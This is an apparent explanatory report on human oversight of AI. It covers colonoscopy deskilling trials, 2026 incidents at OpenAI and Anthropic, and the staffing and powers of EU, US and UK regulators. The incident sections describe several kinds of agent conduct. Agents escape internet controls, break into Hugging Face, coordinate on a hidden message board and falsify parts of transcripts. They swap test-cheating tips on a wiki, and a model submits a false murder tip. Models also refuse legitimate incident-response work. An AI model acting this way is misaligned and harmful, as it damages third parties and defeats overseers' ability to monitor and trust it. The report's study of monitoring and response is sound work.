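A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The three who did the fewest examinations in the final phase had all started with below-average detection rates.

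This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors no longer had AI in the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the effect could be temporary. The trial also left out the smallest growths, the ones AI mostly helps doctors find. And its margin of error is consistent with a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%.

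A Japanese hospital resembled the Polish centres more closely, because its doctors worked both with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, carried out by 53 doctors according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had been good at it from the start. However, the study did not assign patients at random, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

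In the Japanese data, doctors found more cancers and advanced growths without AI than with it, as Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They suggested that the tool may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team reported 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They argued that these numbers were small and that the cancers, which averaged about 2 centimetres across, were too large for AI to make much difference to finding them. They think the patients probably differed in ways the study did not measure.

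Two later studies have not confirmed the Polish result. It still justifies measuring how well doctors perform without AI wherever they use it routinely, but it is too weak to justify withdrawing the tools. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in an order decided by chance. Such trials would separate the effect of the tool from the effects of events such as the suspension of screening.

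### Where work and the laboratory disagree

The laboratory and workplace findings agree most strongly about rare errors. The laboratory results suggested that people would catch a smaller share of errors at work, where errors are rarer. Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, caught a far smaller share than the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures. The tasks differed too much for rarity to explain the whole gap, but the decline within sessions suggests that long runs of harmless requests wear down attention. Lack of knowledge also weakens oversight in both settings. The crowdworkers did worst on errors that required understanding the reporting rules, and developers trusted agents most readily on subjects they did not know.

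The evidence conflicts most clearly on how readily people accept what an AI suggests or asks to do. In the experiments, physicians, recruiters and bankers often rejected advice that would have helped them, while Claude Code's users approved nearly all of the agent's requests. This is probably because people in the experiments usually had their own answer to defend. Someone who has asked an agent to do a job has no such answer, and refusing a request delays their own work. Findings about people who distrust an AI's advice may therefore not predict well how people will supervise an agent.

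Experiments also tend to begin only after the AI has answered. A test that measures only rejected outputs would not count a developer's rule barring an agent from deleting files, although that rule might prevent more harm than any amount of reading outputs. In a fairer test, overseers would first set the agent's permissions and agree on its plan. Researchers would then plant faults in the work and count how many cause damage.

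## What incidents show about noticing and responding

Real incidents come closer to that test than most experiments do. When an agent does something it shouldn't, the record shows who noticed, when, and what they decided. Incidents also involve people whom experimenters rarely study, such as the engineer on call and the manager who can shut a system down. In 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of how its models broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic published one about unintended actions on real websites. In both cases, the overseers were the company's own staff, and most of the problems arose in tests rather than in customer use.

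### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One of them was a research model it never intended to release. The models got past the controls on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

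| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server | Took the server offline, then closed the gaps they knew of |
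| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face | Tests went on |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff connected the alert with the break-in | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

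By late May, someone at OpenAI had seen both behaviours that later led to the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Staff had come across it at least twice by then. OpenAI is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

The June decision is more defensible than it now looks. Suspicious activity is weaker evidence of a problem during a hacking test, because the models are supposed to be attacking something. The responders had also identified the source, which may have made the alert seem resolved. But they apparently didn't ask whether the agents were still doing their assigned task.

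The responders acted the same day, 5 July, but treated the event as a security fault. They closed the routes the agents had used, and the tests restarted two days later. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. The break-in came from test runs that began after the restart, so stopping the June run would have prevented it only if staff had also held back the later runs. The restart was probably the more harmful mistake, and the leaders made it without information their colleagues had.

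### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days after it ended. The company knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reports that co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

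The company's responders first tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but the models refused much of the work because of their safety restrictions. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A security team that plans to rely on an AI model in an emergency should check beforehand whether the model will do the work.

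OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. Its investigators found Hugging Face access credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because it was investigating their theft.

Stopping the models then took longer than finding them. To stop a model completely, a company has to know everywhere it is running. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down. They later found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

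### What officials and outside investigators learned

It is less clear when governments found out. Reuters had reported that Hugging Face informed the FBI, but on 29 July Forlini still could not establish whether or when this had happened, and the FBI declined to comment. Members of Congress reacted within two days of OpenAI's public statement. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two representatives introduced a bill on 23 July that named the incident as an example, but the bill would not require reports of events during structured testing.

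On 30 July, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a European trade body for small technology companies had complained that the response was "silence". The European Commission's power to investigate and fine the makers of such models began three days later. Public silence doesn't prove that nobody had briefed officials. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

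Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI but reached no verdict on how its staff had responded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers what the models did from 7 to 13 July. Its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, as well as the earlier incidents during training.

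Two of their findings still matter to overseers. First, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the three investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Second, agents had falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. Even so, a reviewer who relies on transcripts needs a second record that the agents cannot alter.

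The account of who decided what at OpenAI therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly than the company does that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, but Axios was relying on the same report. Embedded assessors might one day provide an independent account, if their terms let them examine staff decisions as well as model behaviour.

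### A rule for stopping

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or testing.

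The company has also changed what happens after an alert:

1. The monitoring software notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after it picks up something worrying.
2. For the most severe alerts, it pages someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
3. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
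4. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

The first and third steps add up to about an hour. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. An hour would have been fast enough in that case, provided the monitor detected the trouble early.

The important change is that the new rule requires staff to have a reason to continue. In June, they looked for a reason to stop and didn't find one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause delays testing by one day and a break-in does as much damage as a 100-day delay. A pause is then worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a break-in. Nobody on call at night can estimate so small a chance in half an hour, so it makes sense for managers to decide in advance whether to pause.

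It is uncertain whether the rule would have changed the June decision. The activity was real, so the responders couldn't have dismissed the alert as false. But the 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts, and the person or program grading this one might have ranked it lower. On the separate problem of the July restart, OpenAI says it is making clearer who can approve restarting a run, but this helps only if that person hears what other teams have seen.

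OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had improved the monitor using lessons from that incident. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never seen, and a rehearsal could show whether the people it pages pause the work.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

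On 18 July, the day before OpenAI's second alert, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

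The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, though officials did not explain why. Nobody at the police department knew about it until Anthropic contacted the department, and staff then found it in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and another nine to tell the police, on 7 October. The police told CBS News that the company stopped the automated testing process when it discovered the tip (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). They called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, and at 81 days it was closer to three months. The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72, because by then Anthropic knew what had happened and whom it affected. It may have been checking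 for similar cases, but it could have sent a first warning in the meantime.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. As Passi and Singh pointed out, setting limits beforehand works only for problems that people have foreseen. Even a clearer instruction might not have been enough. In a different test, the same model submitted a form several times despite instructions to stop before the final submission, because it expected another confirmation page.

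These were two of several cases that Anthropic made public on 9 October. Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

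### Finding old incidents

The false tip came to light in a year when Anthropic repeatedly found problems it had missed. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing their records. A week later it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, the earliest in April. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

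That review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set it should have included. Staff found the missing set in August, while putting together transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

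A search on this scale is possible only because software does nearly all the reading. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts, eight hours a day, would need more than 19,000 working days. But the first miss was also made by software, an AI agent whose search overlooked the set containing the January case. Anthropic had relied on that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The set was found only because staff were preparing records for an outsider.

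Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it establishes that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It has ended some public evaluations or moved them offline, and it is fixing training tasks that reward models for working around restrictions on their tools. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped all of them, but as with OpenAI's monitor, the company already knew what those cases looked like.

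An earlier change may do more to speed up the response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. That person investigates after the task has stopped, which is much easier than deciding under pressure whether to stop it.

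### Where the time went

The table counts days from the first sign in each case, whether or not anyone saw it at the time. OpenAI gives only an approximate date for when its staff first saw a sign, so the OpenAI figures start from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the internal server.

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff see early signs | Server taken offline, 5 July | About 40 days |
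| OpenAI | Staff see early signs | Tests begin to stop, 19 July | About 54 days |
| OpenAI | First security alert, 27 June | Tests begin to stop, 19 July | 22 days |
| OpenAI | Break-in begins, 11 July | Hugging Face told, 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic, false tip | Tip submitted, 18 July | Found and testing stopped, 28 September | 72 days |
| Anthropic, false tip | Tip found, 28 September | Police told, 7 October | 9 days |
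| Anthropic, hacking tests | Earliest of the first three incidents, April | Review begins and tests stop, 23 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, hacking tests | Fourth incident, January | Found, August | About 7 months |

The two longest delays at OpenAI and Anthropic had different causes. OpenAI's staff saw the signs within weeks of the agents' first messages, but did not report them to the people who needed to know or treat them as a reason to stop. At Anthropic, nobody had read the transcripts that contained the signs. Better detection would have helped Anthropic most. A faster alert at OpenAI in June would have reached the same on-call staff, who would still have had no firm rule for how to respond.

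In both July and September, Anthropic stopped the same day it learned of the problem, but in July it stopped only hacking tests. The process that had produced the false tip apparently ran for another 67 days, and the company did not extend the internet cutoff to all internal evaluations until October. OpenAI's response on 5 July was also too narrow, because the company repaired one server and left the agents' behaviour unexplained. Both companies fixed the part that had visibly failed before asking where else the same thing could happen.

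In both cases, the people affected were told late. Hugging Face spent the week after the break-in investigating an attacker whose developer could have identified it. Luckily, Hugging Face's own staff had already noticed the break-in, and in Philadelphia the tip went to spam. Neither defence depended on the AI company, which is a good argument for organisations to keep their own defences. AI companies could help by deciding beforehand whom they will call and how soon, even if they can give little more than a date and a warning in the first call.

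### The incidents nobody reports

These cases don't establish what share of agent misbehavior overseers catch, because nobody outside the companies knows how many other times agents misbehaved. Companies rarely report tests that an engineer halted after ten minutes, so the public record makes overseers look slower than they are. The record also omits failures nobody has found yet, which makes overseers look better than they are. Published incidents can't be used to determine which distortion is larger.

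The companies also chose most of what the public knows. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to release so much detail. METR's staff could describe the terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact other non-public information. METR's staff also acknowledged that, while drafting, they had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the incident, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Another company might conclude from the lawsuit that it is safer to disclose less.

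Accounts from those affected are a useful check on AI companies' reports. The Philadelphia police issued a statement before Anthropic's report came out, and reporters used it to establish the date of discovery and therefore the length of the delay. Hugging Face published its technical account about a month before OpenAI's. But an organisation can only give its account if it knows that something happened, and the police didn't know at first.

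A company that wanted to show its overseers were improving could publish its near misses as well. Each quarter it would report how many severe alerts it had, how many were real, how often staff paused the work and how long they took to do so. The software that pages staff should already record most of these numbers.

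## What regulators have: powers, staff and money

A company may prefer to keep its near misses private, and only an authority with legal powers can force it to disclose them. To use those powers well, the authority needs a law that covers the system, staff who understand it, and early reports of failures. The European Union has tried to give one body all of these for the most capable models.

### What the AI Office can demand

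The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, all of these companies have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models have also had to reduce "systemic risks". These include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

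For the first year the Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it can compel them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. The Office can demand documents and information about a model.
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to do the work.
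3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to fix the problem. In an extreme case it can make the company restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. According to Mondaq (2026), the same limit applies to a company that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation.

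The Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company before evaluating a model or ordering a change. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases. This suits an office with few staff because negotiating commitments takes less work than imposing a contested fine, though someone still has to check that the company keeps them.

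### About 36 people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Other counts are close. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives 37. A Commission official told Soares that 38 people worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

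It is less clear whether the Office is growing. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. In October, AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, published in The New Indian Express, put the whole Office at around 125 staff, fewer than the July total. The two counts may include different kinds of staff, so they don't show that people have left.

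Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the size of the evaluation unit. Even with money for new posts, the EU may not fill them quickly, because it has to compete with salaries at AI companies while using fixed pay scales, as Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* points out.

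The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, also expanded the Office's responsibilities to include AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore has to supervise some finished products as well as the models behind them. A panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. They can help judge difficult cases, but the panel also advises every national authority and cannot replace full-time evaluators.

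### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August.

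Virkkunen later explained that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty others had received questions about copyright and training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. The safety questions covered:

- how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
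- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Office also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Its questions are a sensible start because the answers would show whether each company has the basic means to notice a failure, though not whether those means work. At OpenAI, for example, an accurate description of the monitoring software would have been reassuring unless someone asked whether staff had switched it on for the hacking tests.

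Companies have a legal duty to answer, and if one doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the rules had already made companies give regulators information, but he declined to give details. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the copyright requests a necessary first step but wrote that requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act.

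By mid-October the EU was investigating the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Fines are not yet a fair measure of the Office's work. Christoph compares that work with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Companies still took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The team behind those cases had more staff than the Office, as well as years of experience in competition law.

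Some obstacles have little to do with staff. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The Office can order a company to provide access, but it can't overrule a government that forbids the export. The same official admitted the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Fining OpenAI would then be partly a trade decision, and hiring more evaluators would not make it easier.

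### Which incidents reach a regulator

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also tested whether regulators learn of failures in time. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives these as 15 days in general and two days for the most severe incidents.

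Three incidents involving OpenAI show how differently this has worked in practice.

| Incident | What OpenAI's agents did | What reached the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into another company's systems | OpenAI briefed the Commission before telling the public |
| German wiki, spring | Used a little-visited website for about two months to swap tips on cheating in tests | A report, on a date the Commission will not give |
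| RubyGems, May | Escaped a test and interacted with an outside service for programmers | No formal report |

The Hugging Face briefing is a partial answer to the complaint that Europe did not respond to the break-in. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. But officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told them about their incidents before the public knew.

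The wiki case is more worrying. Outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits to the wiki by AI agents. When its moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup. OpenAI confirmed its role on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that, according to Reuters, the company's leaders had known for weeks. Without the date of the EU filing, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI informed the regulator promptly or only when journalists were about to publish the story.

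OpenAI may not have broken a clear rule. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit either category well. OpenAI had treated Hugging Face as a security incident and the wiki as misalignment. A company can therefore affect what a regulator hears by how it classifies an incident.

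The RubyGems case raises the same difficulty. The Commission knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but confirmed that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

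A reporting threshold based on harm also delays the warning to regulators. OpenAI's message board and its agents' first unauthorised access to the internet both came weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and neither had seriously hurt anyone by then. To prevent harm, a regulator needs to hear about events like these. It could require a short notice whenever an agent gets past a control and reaches an outside system, whether or not damage follows.

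Wider reporting would take staff time. To use invented numbers, if ten companies each sent 20 such notices a month and each notice took one person a day to assess, the work would take 200 working days a month. That is about ten full-time staff, more than a quarter of the evaluation unit. The Office could reduce this by reading most notices briefly and investigating only repeated or unexplained ones.

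### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

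New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The attorney general enforces it, and the law creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state's law specifies how many staff should do this work, so New York's shorter deadline does not guarantee that anyone will read a report sooner.

Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki and Hugging Face incidents. Under California's definition, for example, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if the model causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of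 catastrophe. A company could reasonably conclude that a break-in with no injuries falls outside these definitions.

The framework requirement has a different weakness, because the company writes the document that the state enforces. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). An enforcer would have to establish what the company had promised before it could show a violation. The state could avoid many of these disputes by asking for clearer wording when a company first publishes its framework.

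### Models that never reach the market

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office's strongest powers cover models still in testing, as the models in several of the 2026 incidents were. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission said that companies' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Regnier added that the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

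Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, see a gap in current rules, which they argue do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the AI Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. The power to recall a model from the market is not much use if the company never placed it there.

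The Commission's reading of companies' duties is plausible. A company that has to manage the risk of losing control of a model can't sensibly wait until release, because it could lose control during a test. But a duty that applies during testing doesn't establish which orders the Office can give. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can reply that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He wants regulators to spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved a safety problem. Anthropic cut off access this way voluntarily in October, so the measure is feasible.

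Liability law could also put pressure on companies, but the EU has shelved its plans for AI-specific liability rules. Under the EU's general rules on defective products, Gori said, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. A court would have to decide whether an AI company can use that defence when its agents escape, or whether it must show what it did to prevent the escape.

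### National authorities and the delayed rules

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise most of the AI that people encounter at work, including ordinary hospital, recruitment and banking systems. Many EU countries were late in setting these authorities up. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate them, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing reported by Yicai.

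Some of the other 19 countries may have chosen an authority without completing the notification, and the count is nine months old. But in August the Commission still warned that enforcement would depend on countries properly designating and funding their authorities. By then, national authorities were already responsible for enforcing the Act's bans and transparency rules against most AI systems.

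The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, were originally due to start in August 2026. The table shows when they now start under the Act's timetable.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers; duties to label chatbots and deepfakes |
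| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law covers |

The Brussels Times (2026) attributes the last two dates to the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that check whether products comply. This was reasonable, because a hospital can't easily follow a rule when nobody has worked out what compliance means. The delay also gives countries more time to hire inspectors.

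The delay leaves people affected by these systems in the meantime less protected. The head-scan tool would probably belong to the last group, because it is a medical device. Until August 2028, its regulator can use medical-device law to address unsafe performance, but cannot use the AI Act to require a design that supports effective oversight. Countries could use the wait to test whether their inspectors can recognise a badly designed oversight system, starting with the tools already in their public hospitals.

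### Thirteen British regulators

Britain has chosen to rely on existing regulators and laws. At least 13 bodies have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none works only on AI. On 4 February 2026, three of them gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that they considered the law largely adequate for dealing with discrimination by AI, and that they mainly lacked money and staff.

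The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the law against discrimination. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when this was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. She said the freeze amounted to a 35% cut. On that basis, the commission would need about £26 million today to match its 2012 spending power, before taking on any extra work on AI.

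The frozen budget is a matter of record, and the effect the regulators described is likely, even though regulators asking for money have an interest in describing a shortage. Much of their enforcement begins only after somebody has complained or suffered harm. This approach is poorly suited to the kind of discrimination that the Joint Research Centre found in its hiring experiment, where the bias was visible only across many decisions. A rejected applicant sees one decision and has little reason to complain. To find the pattern, a regulator would need enough staff to request and analyse employers' records.

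Committee members were interested in a dedicated AI regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines, which have their own regulator in every developed country. The regulators preferred a body to coordinate their work, because AI is a general-purpose technology that causes different problems in each sector. Four of them have cooperated since 2020 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which shares knowledge and forms joint teams.

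They have an interest in keeping their own responsibilities, but their argument is still good for many uses of AI. A regulator that knows how banks lend is better placed to judge a lending model than a new agency would be. The medicines comparison works better for frontier models. A medicines regulator can refuse a product before anyone takes it, while the three bodies that gave evidence cannot approve or refuse new AI products and can act only once somebody uses them. Britain does test frontier models through its AI Security Institute, but a testing body fills this gap only if it can also block a release.

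### What financial supervisors know

Many financial regulators know little about AI, even though they are used to demanding data, suggests a survey of 130 central banks and financial authorities that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published in April 2026. Only 24% collected data on how the industry was adopting AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

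The survey also covered 350 financial firms and more than 140 AI vendors. Firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, and only about two in ten authorities reported advanced use. This gap is less alarming than the missing data, because a supervisor can check a bank's records without using AI heavily. The report nevertheless recommends that regulators adopt AI agents to keep up with the systems they oversee. Regulators would then have to oversee those agents too, which brings problems of attention and lost skill.

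Missing data matters most for risks that no single bank can see. In the survey, 76% of industry respondents relied on OpenAI. A bank may have a sensible plan for losing its AI supplier, but if many banks have the same plan, they could all turn to the same alternative on the same day. Only an authority that collects data from all of them could detect this risk in advance.

Dependence on suppliers also complicates some financial officials' suggestion that a bank should simply answer for results. Regulators generally hold the firm responsible whether it built its AI or bought it. The Cambridge researchers warn that this approach becomes harder to apply when an outside company both provides and manages a more autonomous system. The bank may be legally responsible for an agent it cannot inspect or correct.

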